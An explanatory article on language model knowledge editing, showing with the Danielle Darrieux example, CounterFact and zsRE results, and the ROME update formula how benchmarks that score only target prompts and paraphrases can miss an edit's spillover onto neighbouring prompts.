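# How language model editing benchmarks can miss an edit's effect on similar prompts

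## What is a model edit, and which answers should it change?

Model editing is the practice of changing one answer of a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model reliably gives "Seattle" the highest probability. That fact is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Stored facts don't update when the world changes, for example when a country gets a new prime minister. Retraining a large model to correct one such fact is expensive and often impractical (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*), so researchers look for cheaper and more local repairs.

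An edit can produce the desired answer but also unintentionally change other answers. Checking for this requires first deciding which answers the edit should change.

### Facts and edits

Editing researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The fact that the French film actress Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking French becomes (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and puts a new object o* in place of the old one:

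(Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French) → (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, English)

A model takes text as input, not triples, so the editor also needs a target prompt, here "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The old answer is "French" and the new answer is "English". *counterfact tracing*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists this prompt with French as the true completion and English as the false one.

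The edit deliberately makes the model wrong. The example comes from CounterFact, a collection of false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for testing editors in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Earlier tests often used new answers that the model already rated as likely, which made success easy. False answers mostly start with a low probability, so they are harder to install. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) still uses Darrieux's switch from French to English as an illustration.

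There are many ways to carry out the switch. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) sorts them into four families.

- **Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the new fact until the new answer becomes likely. It has a reputation for damaging other knowledge, which *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) blames on flawed implementations.
- **Trained editor networks**, such as KE and MEND, are second networks that learn in advance how to turn a single example into a change of the first model's weights. An edit to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then takes about a tenth of a second, after hours or days of preparation.
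- **Locate-then-edit methods**, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, pick the layers thought to hold the fact and rewrite their weights.
- **External memories** leave the model's weights alone and keep the edits in a separate store.

SERAC, the external memory that Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) present in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, explicitly selects which prompts an edit should affect. For each new prompt, a small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers as before. Liu and colleagues do not count systems that only retrieve stored facts as model editing, because the parameters stay the same. But an editor that rewrites weights also implicitly determines which prompts an edit affects, through how the new weights change the model's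 answers.

### The edit scope

Mitchell and colleagues define an edit's scope as the set of prompts whose correct answers it affects. A good edit changes the model's answers to these prompts without causing spillover, which is any change in its answers to other prompts.

The target prompt is inside by definition. The difficult cases are the prompts that resemble it, and they come in several kinds:

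| Kind of prompt | Example | Suitable answer before the edit | Suitable answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Danielle Darrieux's native language is | French | English |
| Implied fact | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue belongs to the branch of languages called | Romance | Germanic |
| Negated prompt | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | English, among others | French, among others |
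| Neighbourhood prompt | The native language of Montesquieu is | French | French |
| Same-subject prompt | The profession of Danielle Darrieux is | actress | actress |

Implied facts follow from the edit combined with something the model already contains. English is a Germanic language, so if an edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, her mother tongue should also become a Germanic language. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) gives a less direct example. If an edit moves the university education of the software engineer Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the city he lived in as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. Most of the editing methods tested in that paper struggled with implied changes like this. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) adds reversed facts. If the edit names a new president of a country,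 the answer to which country that person leads should change too. Both surveys use the term "portability" for success on such prompts.

The negated prompt belongs inside the edit's scope because its answer should change. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" was true before the edit, and it is false afterwards if the model treats the new fact as a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests for this reversal and counts an edited model as hallucinating if it still completes the negated sentence with "English". The scope also includes other prompts whose new answer is not "English". A language-branch question should receive "Germanic", and a true-or-false question about whether Darrieux grew up speaking French should receive "false".

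Neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject. Montesquieu's mother tongue, for example, was French regardless of what Darrieux's was. Same-subject prompts keep Darrieux and change the relation, for example to her profession, which doesn't depend on her mother tongue either.

Two prompts can look alike even though an edit should change the answer to only one of them. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" differ only in the name, but editing the first answer should leave the second unchanged. The question about language branches shares fewer words with the edited prompt, yet its answer should change. Mitchell and colleagues searched for unaffected questions that were close to the edited one, using a sentence-embedding model, which represents sentences as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. One of their edits concerns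 how the ship USS Lawrence was classified. The same question about USS Sumner must keep its answer, while a true-or-false question about whether USS Lawrence belonged to a particular class of destroyer falls within the edit's scope.

*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* uses Darrieux to illustrate an editing method that has to convey the same distinction through text alone. The method leaves the weights unchanged and places worked examples before the question. Some of them pair a new fact with a prompt that the fact should not affect. For instance, one example follows a line that makes Polish the mother tongue of the writer Daniel-Rops with the prompt about Montesquieu, whose answer is still "French".

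### Where the boundary is a matter of judgment

Some prompts are hard to classify as inside or outside an edit's scope. *SWEA* (2024) shows how GPT-J completed a prompt about Danielle Darrieux's birthplace after several editors had changed her native language from French to English. With MEMIT the completion was "London, England", and with PMET it was the United Kingdom. With GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, it was still France. On a strict reading, her birthplace is outside the scope, because plenty of people born in France grow up speaking English and the edit gives no information about where her family lived. On a looser reading, a native English speaker probably comes from an English-speaking country, so London is a sensible inference. Whoever builds the test has to choose a reading, and that choice can affect whether an editor looks precise or sloppy. The strict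 reading seems the better default for a test of spillover, since allowing inferences that are only probable would let an editor change a great deal.

Even a paraphrase can differ in meaning from the edited prompt. CounterFact takes its paraphrases from a set of sentence templates for each relation and treats them as equivalent. But the mother-tongue prompts in *Persuasion Tokens* include "Moritz Cantor spoke the language", and people can speak languages other than their mother tongue. If an edit made English Darrieux's mother tongue, she would presumably still have spoken French after a career in French cinema.

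Mitchell and colleagues grant that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous", so for each edit the dataset supplies examples that belong inside and outside the scope, and these define the intended scope. When several edits go into one model, the combined scope is the union of the separate ones. For example, if someone also edits the model's answer about Montesquieu's mother tongue, the Montesquieu prompt falls inside the combined scope and is no longer a control.

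### Three criteria, scored in several ways

Most evaluations of editors use three criteria, under names that vary from paper to paper.

**Efficacy**, also called reliability or success rate, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the target prompt. **Generalisation**, or generality, is how often the edit carries over to other prompts inside its scope. These are usually paraphrases, and implied facts are measured separately, as portability. **Specificity**, or locality, is how well the edited model preserves the original answers to prompts outside the scope.

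The scoring rules matter as much as the names. Meng and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as effective when the new answer has become more probable than the old one on the target prompt:

$$P_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid \text{target prompt}) > P_{\text{after}}(o \mid \text{target prompt})$$

Efficacy is then the share of edits for which this holds. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) requires the new answer to have the highest probability, and *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match with it. Suppose that after the Darrieux edit the most likely next token is "a" with probability 0.30, followed by "English" with 0.20 and "French" with 0.05 (invented numbers). The edit passes the comparison because "English" is more likely than "French", but it fails the highest-probability test because "a" is more likely than both. Two papers can therefore report quite different efficacy for the same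 edited model.

Specificity varies more, because it depends on which prompts outside the edit's scope the test includes. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of editing a fact about the president of Mexico and checking that the capital of France is still Paris. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also describes its control prompts as semantically independent of the edited fact. CounterFact uses neighbours such as Montesquieu, who share the relation and the old answer with the edited subject. A "locality" score can come from either kind of prompt.

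An editor can do well on one criterion at the expense of another. In *ALOE*'s comparison on the model Qwen3-8B, with up to 1,301 edits applied one after another, ROME carried edits over to rephrased questions, but its locality was at most 0.20 out of 1. The paper's own method kept locality at 0.981 or above on every model and dataset, but its generalisation ranged only from 0.217 to 0.472.

An output-shifting benchmark scores only whether the new answer appears on the target prompt and its rewordings, so it covers efficacy and the easier part of generalisation. This measures whether the editor can produce the output its user wants, but the benchmark has no prompts whose answers should stay the same. A model that answered "English" to every prompt after an edit would get full marks. A milder version of this failure does occur. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language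 Models* (2024) notes that some edited models often produce the new answer whenever the subject's name comes up. Such a model would pass on any wording of a prompt about Darrieux's mother tongue, but might well get her profession wrong.

### Measuring how far an answer has moved

Checks for spillover often look at a single answer, such as whether "French" still beats "English" for Montesquieu. But a model's response to a prompt is a whole distribution of probabilities, and the distribution can shift a good deal while its favourite stays in first place. The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With P for the distribution before the edit and Q for the one after it, and the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary,

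$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The formula takes the logarithm of each token's old probability divided by its new one, then averages these logarithms, giving more weight to tokens that were more likely before the edit. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

For the Montesquieu prompt, again with invented numbers, "French" has probability 0.80 and "English" 0.05 before the edit. Afterwards they have 0.50 and 0.35, and every other token's probability is unchanged. The edit was about somebody else, yet it moved 0.30 of the probability from "French" to "English", the edit's new answer. A test that only compares the two answers records no damage, because "French" is still clearly more likely. The KL divergence is 0.80 × log(0.80/0.50) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.35), or about 0.28 with natural logarithms.

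The order of the two distributions matters: swapping P and Q in the same example gives about 0.45. When Liu and colleagues measure specificity, they put the original model first and apply the formula at the last token of the question, just before the model begins its answer. Using only this position makes the measure simple to compute, but it misses changes that appear only later in a longer reply.

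KL divergence also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. An edit that successfully inserts a false fact should produce a large value on the target prompt, since probability has to move from "French" to "English", but the same value on the Montesquieu prompt is spillover.

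## Why can an edit score perfectly on its target and still change neighbouring answers?

A score on the target prompt depends only on how the edited model answers the target prompt. Many different edited models give the right answer there and disagree about nearly everything else. Suppose three imaginary editors each change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English:

- Editor A changes that one fact, along with anything that follows from it.
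- Editor B makes the model answer "English" to every question about anyone's mother tongue.
- Editor C makes the model answer "English" to every question that names Darrieux.

| Prompt | Suitable answer after the edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English | pass | pass | pass |
| Paraphrase: Danielle Darrieux's native language is | English | pass | pass | pass |
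| Distant control: The capital of France is | Paris | pass | pass | pass |
| Neighbourhood: The native language of Montesquieu is | French | pass | fail | pass |
| Same subject: The profession of Danielle Darrieux is | actress | pass | pass | fail |
| Negated: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | French, among others | pass | fail | fail |

All three editors pass the first three rows, so a benchmark made up of those rows would give each of them full marks. B fails the neighbourhood prompt but passes the same-subject prompt, while C does the reverse. Both fail the negated prompt here, but it can't replace the other two, because an editor could handle the word "not" correctly and still make the model say that Montesquieu's native language was English.

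B and C are caricatures, though at least one real editor has come close to B.

### Why more paraphrases don't help

Every paraphrase of the target prompt mentions both Darrieux and her mother tongue, so it triggers Editor B, which responds to the mother-tongue part, and Editor C, which responds to the name. B and C would pass however many paraphrases a benchmark contained. Paraphrases are useful for detecting the opposite fault, an edit so narrow that the model outputs "English" after one exact string but still outputs "French" when the wording changes slightly.

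Efficacy and paraphrase scores only use prompts inside the edit scope, so two edited models that agree on all of those prompts get identical scores, even if they behave differently outside it. Every other possible prompt is outside the scope, which is too many to check. Any test for spillover therefore has to use a sample, and the test's usefulness depends on where the sample comes from.

Testing only inside the scope also creates an incentive to make edits too broad. Widening an edit can raise its score by covering an awkwardly worded paraphrase, and never lowers it. Someone who tunes an editor only on efficacy and paraphrases could drift towards B or C without seeing the scores drop.

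### What an unrelated control question can detect

One remedy is to add a question unrelated to the edit, as the dataset zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) does. zsRE is a question-answering dataset from 2017 that the KE paper later used to test edits. Each record has a question with its answer, a rephrased version of the question and one control question, which the MEND paper added. The rephrased versions come from back-translation, in which software translates the question into another language and back again, changing the wording.

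Meng and colleagues print a sample record in which the edit concerns the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned (1958). The control question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia, ended. This control would not detect an edit that also changed the model's answers about every other tank.

Their evaluation applied seven editors to GPT-2 XL, using 10,000 such records. Efficacy ranged from 65.5% to 99.8%. Specificity, here the model's accuracy on the control questions, barely changed. It was 24.2% for the unedited model and between 23.2% and 24.9% for the edited ones, with a margin of error of about half a point. Meng and colleagues concluded that this specificity score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because the controls come from a huge space of possible facts and damage is most likely on neighbouring subjects.

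Randomly chosen control questions can miss nearly all of an edit's side effects. Suppose that each edit disturbs the answers to 1,000 questions out of a pool of a million (invented numbers). A random control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them, so 10,000 edits with one control each would produce about ten disturbed controls. GPT-2 XL answered only about a quarter of the control questions correctly before editing, so it would lose two or three correct answers in total. Specificity would fall by about 0.02 percentage points, far less than the margin of error, even though every edit had changed a thousand answers.

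The low starting accuracy is a separate problem, because accuracy stays the same when an edit replaces one wrong answer with another. The answers to about three quarters of the control questions could change in this way without affecting the score.

Distant controls do detect severe damage. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, applied long sequences of edits to Llama-3-8B. Its specificity on zsRE fell from 32.09% before editing to 0.22% after the MEMIT edits, and to zero after the edits made with two other editors, PRUNE and RECT. These models could no longer answer questions properly, and asking unrelated questions is a good way to detect this. But unrelated questions can't distinguish a precise edit from one that changes a few thousand related answers in a model that otherwise works normally.

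Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) separated the two kinds of control in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, a year before CounterFact appeared. They noted that researchers normally measured retention on random subsets of a dataset, because they had to repeat the measurement after every edit. They added a second measure for statements that resemble the edited one but are logically independent of it. For an edit to "A viper is a vertebrate", a random control is "Chile is a country" and a close control is that vipers are venomous. In another of their datasets, the edit concerns an award Mary Good received, and the close control is a question about where she was educated. Both close controls are same-subject controls, so in the three-editor table they would catch C and miss B.

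### How CounterFact picks its neighbours

CounterFact uses neighbourhood prompts as its close controls. It has 21,919 records, and each one starts from a true fact in ParaRel, an older collection that comes with hand-written sentence templates for every relation. One template for the sport that somebody plays is "{} plays the sport of", where any athlete's name can fill the gap. Meng and colleagues build a record in four steps:

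1. They fill one template with the subject's name to make the target prompt.
2. They draw a false new answer from the answers that ParaRel contains for the same relation. A language therefore replaces a language, and a city replaces a city.
3. They fill two other templates for the relation with the same name to make two paraphrases.
4. They search Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that have the same relation and the same old answer. They put these names into the templates and sample ten of the resulting prompts as neighbourhood prompts.

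*CollabEdit* (2024) reproduces the Darrieux record. Both paraphrases open with an irrelevant sentence (one is about an unreleased album) before mentioning Darrieux, so they also test whether the edit still works in an unfamiliar context. The ten neighbourhood prompts cover only eight people, because the politician François Bayrou appears three times. These eight count as neighbours of Darrieux, a film actress, only because they grew up speaking French. Five of them have been prime minister of France.

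In the record for Gazi University, the edit changes the university's location from Ankara to Glasgow. The neighbours are similarly mixed and include a bank, an airline, the Turkish Red Crescent and a football club, all with headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects over random ones because they expected them to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal representations. A change to the weights meant for the edited subject would then be more likely to affect its neighbours.

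All three scores use the comparison already described for efficacy, between the edited model's probabilities for the old answer *o* and the new answer *o\**:

- The **Efficacy Score** (ES) is the share of target prompts for which P(*o\**) > P(*o*).
- The **Paraphrase Score** (PS) is the share of paraphrases for which P(*o\**) > P(*o*).
- The **Neighborhood Score** (NS) is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which P(*o*) > P(*o\**).

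The inequality turns round in the last one because the old answer is still correct for the neighbours. The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{ES}} + \frac{1}{\text{PS}} + \frac{1}{\text{NS}}}$$

### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. The table shows some of those results alongside the same editors' specificity on zsRE. All figures are percentages except the overall score.

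| Editor | zsRE specificity | Efficacy Score | Paraphrase Score | Neighborhood Score | Overall score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KE | 24.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND-CF | – | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
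| ROME | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any single weight can move. MEND-CF is a version of MEND that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact. ROME, their own method, rewrites the weights of one middle layer.

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL has a Neighborhood Score of 78.1, which is the baseline for judging the edited models. The baseline is below 100 because the unedited model already preferred the edit's new answer to the true one on about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts. ROME scored 75.4, a loss of less than three points, while plain fine-tuning lost nearly half of the original score. On zsRE, the same fine-tuning method had lost only one point.

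MEND-CF comes close to Editor B. It installed every new answer and carried 97.0% of them over to paraphrases, but the edited model also preferred the new answer on 94.5% of the neighbourhood prompts, which gives a Neighborhood Score of 5.5. A score this low means that the edits systematically raised the probability of the new answer for people and places they were not about. Random damage would give a score near 50, because a model that had lost all its knowledge of languages would favour "French" over "English" about half the time.

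An output-shifting benchmark would have ranked this editor first. The average of its Efficacy and Paraphrase Scores is 98.5, narrowly ahead of ROME's 98.2. The harmonic mean reverses the order:

$$S_{\text{MEND-CF}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{97.0} + \frac{1}{5.5}} = \frac{3}{0.0100 + 0.0103 + 0.1818} \approx 14.8$$

Meng and colleagues report an overall score of 14.9, presumably calculated before they rounded the three scores. This is a harmonic mean, in which the smallest number dominates, and the neighbour term makes up about 90% of the denominator. An ordinary average would have been 67.5, which looks respectable. MEND-CF scores less than half as much overall as the unedited model, which hadn't learnt the new facts.

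The overall score can also hide which fault an editor has, so choosing between editors requires separate scores for paraphrases and neighbours. Plain and constrained fine-tuning have almost the same overall score, 65.1 and 66.9. But plain fine-tuning carries edits over to most paraphrases and changes many neighbouring answers, while constrained fine-tuning leaves most neighbouring answers unchanged and misses about half of the paraphrases.

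Results were similar for the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, on 2,000 records. Plain fine-tuning reached an Efficacy Score of 100.0 and a Paraphrase Score of 96.6, but its Neighborhood Score was only 10.3, compared with 83.0 for the unedited model and 78.9 for ROME.

This spillover also appeared in text the edited models wrote. Meng and colleagues used KE, MEND and ROME separately to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, then had each edited model continue a sentence about the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. The KE-edited model wrote that Millikan worked in medicine and had attended medical school, and the MEND-edited model called him an expert on the immune system. The ROME-edited model placed him in astronomy and astrophysics. That is also wrong, but the unedited model had called him an astronomer too, so the ROME edit left the answer roughly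 unchanged.

### How much the comparison proves

Meng and colleagues attribute the contrast between the flat zsRE figures and the spread of Neighborhood Scores to CounterFact's choice of neighbours. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The zsRE edits install true facts, some of which the model already gets right, while the CounterFact edits install false ones and may require larger changes to the weights. On zsRE, the model passes a control only if its most likely answer is correct. The Neighborhood Score instead compares the old answer with the word the edit was meant to promote, so it would probably be more sensitive even with the same controls. A cleaner experiment would keep the edits and scoring rule fixed and vary only how similar the controls are to the edited prompt.

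The main point doesn't depend on zsRE. MEND-CF scored 100.0 on its targets, 97.0 on paraphrases and 5.5 on neighbouring prompts, using the same edits, the same model and the same kind of comparison between two probabilities. These scores show that an edit can do almost perfectly on its target and its paraphrases while changing most of the neighbouring answers in the test.

CounterFact also tests only neighbours that share the old answer, so those in the Darrieux record are all native speakers of French. If the edit also made the model give English as Goethe's native language, the Neighborhood Score would stay the same. The record that *CollabEdit* reproduces contains some prompts about people for whom the new answer, English, was already correct, such as Douglas Adams and Paul McCartney, but none of the three scores uses them.

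The three scores don't include same-subject or negated prompts either. Editor C, which answers "English" to everything about Darrieux, would get the same Efficacy, Paraphrase and Neighborhood Scores as the flawless Editor A. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) identified a related gap, which is that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. Its extension, CounterFact+, addresses this by putting a sentence stating the edit in front of each of these prompts.

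A Neighborhood Score that is low compared with the unedited model's is good evidence of spillover, but a high score rules out only one kind of spillover, so it is weaker evidence that none occurred.

### The same two datasets in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still rely heavily on this pair. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* bases its main results on them and reports results on other datasets in an appendix. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests its edits only on these two datasets, though it also checks whether the edited models can still do four general tasks, including reasoning and question answering. Both datasets also appear in *EvoEdit* (2025), *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), *MetaKE* (2026) and *KLOD* (August 2026).

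*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a third test, ConceptEdit, which covers edits to concepts instead of individual facts. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) adds several tests, including MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to combine an edited fact with others. Even *Beyond Local Edits* (2026), which argues for broader evaluation, uses CounterFact and zsRE in its experiments. Though not a survey of the field, these papers suggest that a new editing method's reputation for precision still depends largely on datasets that researchers were using by 2022.

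The word "specificity" has meanwhile come to cover several measurements. For zsRE, Meng and colleagues counted correct answers. *MoEEdit* (2026) instead counts how often the edited model gives the same answer as it did before the edit, whether or not that answer was correct:

$$\text{Specificity} = \text{share of controls with } \text{answer}_{\text{after}} = \text{answer}_{\text{before}}$$

This is closer to the intended meaning of specificity, and the unedited model scores 100% by definition. *SUIT* (2025) gives a practical reason to do the same. Its CounterFact evaluation uses only facts the model already produces correctly, but the same filter hardly works on zsRE, because its prompts are full questions and a model often begins its reply with words other than the answer. When the filter required Llama 3 to answer the control questions correctly as well, only 144 of 19,086 records remained.

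In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, an editor called UltraEdit raises Llama-3-8B's zsRE specificity, its score on unrelated questions, from 32.09 to 50.26. This score must measure accuracy, because a measure of preserved answers could not rise above the unedited model's level. The score therefore improved because the edits changed many of the model's answers to unrelated questions. Thousands of edits with short answers probably taught the model to begin its replies with the answer. That may be a welcome change, but it is still a change to behaviour the edits were supposed to leave alone.

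The specificity figures that Liu, Gu and colleagues report for CounterFact are also not comparable with the Neighborhood Scores of 2022. On both datasets, they require the expected answer to be the model's most likely one, whereas the Neighborhood Scores only require it to be more likely than one alternative.

The labels can mislead as well. Meng and colleagues' appendix uses "neighborhood prompts" even for the random controls in zsRE, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports a "Neighborhood" result for zsRE although its controls come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries unrelated to the edit. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* wrongly describes CounterFact's neighbourhood measure as a test of multi-step editing. *MetaKE* calls zsRE particularly suitable for evaluating whether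 an edit stays local, although Meng and colleagues had found four years earlier that zsRE's control questions were too insensitive for that. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) is closer to their view, describing CounterFact as the harder of the two benchmarks because its controls are closely related to the edited subject.

The gap between the datasets persists with newer models and editors. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* presents an add-on for locate-then-edit methods that limits the size of what each edit writes into the weights. After long sequences of edits with this method, Llama-3-8B's specificity on zsRE was 32.15, compared with 32.09 for the unedited model. On CounterFact, efficacy was 97.95, but specificity fell from 89.79 to 60.44. With Qwen2.5-7B, specificity rose from 38.60 to 42.52 on zsRE and fell from 86.24 to 73.21 on CounterFact. GPT-J's specificity fell on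 both, by about 5 points on zsRE and 23 on CounterFact. The caveats about different edits and scoring rules apply here too, but anyone who looked only at the zsRE results for Llama-3-8B would conclude that thousands of edits had done the model no harm.

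## Why does changing one fact alter the answers to similar prompts?

A language model uses the same weights to answer many prompts rather than storing each fact separately, so an edit made for one prompt also affects others. This is especially clear in ROME, because one formula describes the entire edit and also gives the size of the change for every other prompt.

### Where ROME intervenes

Models like GPT-2 XL represent each token as a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer adds the results of two operations to that state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but not later ones. A small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's state separately.

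Meng and colleagues looked for the operation that recalls a fact. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Then they restored hidden states, one at a time, to their values from the noise-free run. Some of the states that raised the probability most came just before the answer, as expected. The others were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single state raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, restoring MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

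"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle-layer MLPs take a representation of the subject as input and output facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. The decisive token is usually the last one in the subject's name, but for the location of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". ROME edits at the last token of the name in every case.

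### A layer as a key-value memory

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce the MLP's output, v = Wk, called the value. On this view, the key at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" identifies her, and the value contains what this layer has stored about her, including that she grew up speaking French.

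ROME edits one such layer in three steps:

1. **Find the key k\*.** ROME reads the key at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux", averaged over several short random texts placed before the name.
2. **Find the value v\*.** Without changing any weights, ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "English" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that she remains the same kind of thing.
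3. **Rewrite W** so that k\* now produces v\*.

The penalty in the second step doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model generated text in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

Many different matrices would turn k\* into v\*. ROME chooses the one that fits the layer's existing memories best. If the columns of K are the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of V are their values, the problem is

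$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

and the solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit, so WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint Ŵk\* = v\* with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The constraint then fixes Λ.

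Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 sampled keys. They run Wikipedia articles through the model and collect a key at every token, not only at subject names. C measures how large the components of these keys are in each direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the edit towards directions in which keys from ordinary text usually have small components.

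### The share of the edit that another key receives

Suppose that the edited layer now receives a different key, k, perhaps from a prompt about Montesquieu. Its output is

$$\hat W k = Wk + \Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k) = Wk + \alpha\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the full change that turns Darrieux's old value into her new one. The edit adds the same vector, multiplied by the fraction α, to the output for every other key. For k\* itself α is 1, and for a key that the edit doesn't affect it is 0. It can also be negative, which moves the output in the opposite direction. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same fraction and point out that an edit is lossless only if α is zero for every key that should keep its value.

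In a small example, keys have two coordinates and k\* = (1, 1). C is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 4), which means that the sampled keys use the second direction more heavily than the first. Then C⁻¹ = diag(1, 0.25), and the denominator of α is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The last column gives the cosine similarity with k\*, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

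| Other key k | k\*ᵀC⁻¹k | α | Cosine similarity with k\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1) | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, −4) | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |

The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally similar to k\*, but the first receives 80% of the change and the second only 20%, because C protects the second direction. The key (1, −1) is at a right angle to k\* and still receives 60%. A key's similarity to k\* is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the change it receives.

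### Similar subjects

The formula implies that an edit to one subject will usually also apply in part to subjects with similar keys. This inference from the algebra doesn't establish how many subjects have similar keys in a real model.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average cosine similarity was about 0.04 between keys of different subjects, and 0.88 to 0.92 between differently worded prompts for the same fact. They conclude that C is unnecessary and replace it with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. For keys of equal length, α is then the cosine similarity, so a different subject would receive about 4% of the change on average.

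An average cosine similarity of 0.04 suggests that two subjects picked at random overlap little, but a few pairs could be much closer. Plain cosine similarity also doesn't determine α in editors that keep C. Hu and colleagues studied α itself in the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found overlap in every layer of every model they examined. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones, and the overlap was smaller in larger models. If the keys of subjects follow this pattern, a single edit barely affects most subjects but noticeably changes a few, which random control questions would probably miss.

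Small effects from many edits can also add up. In the derivation by Hu and colleagues, each new edit adds some fraction of its change to every other output. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 edits make changes of the same size, and each adds 1% of its change to the output for a particular key. The total effect on that output is 20 times one full edit if all the changes point in the same direction, and still about 0.45 times one full edit if the directions are random.

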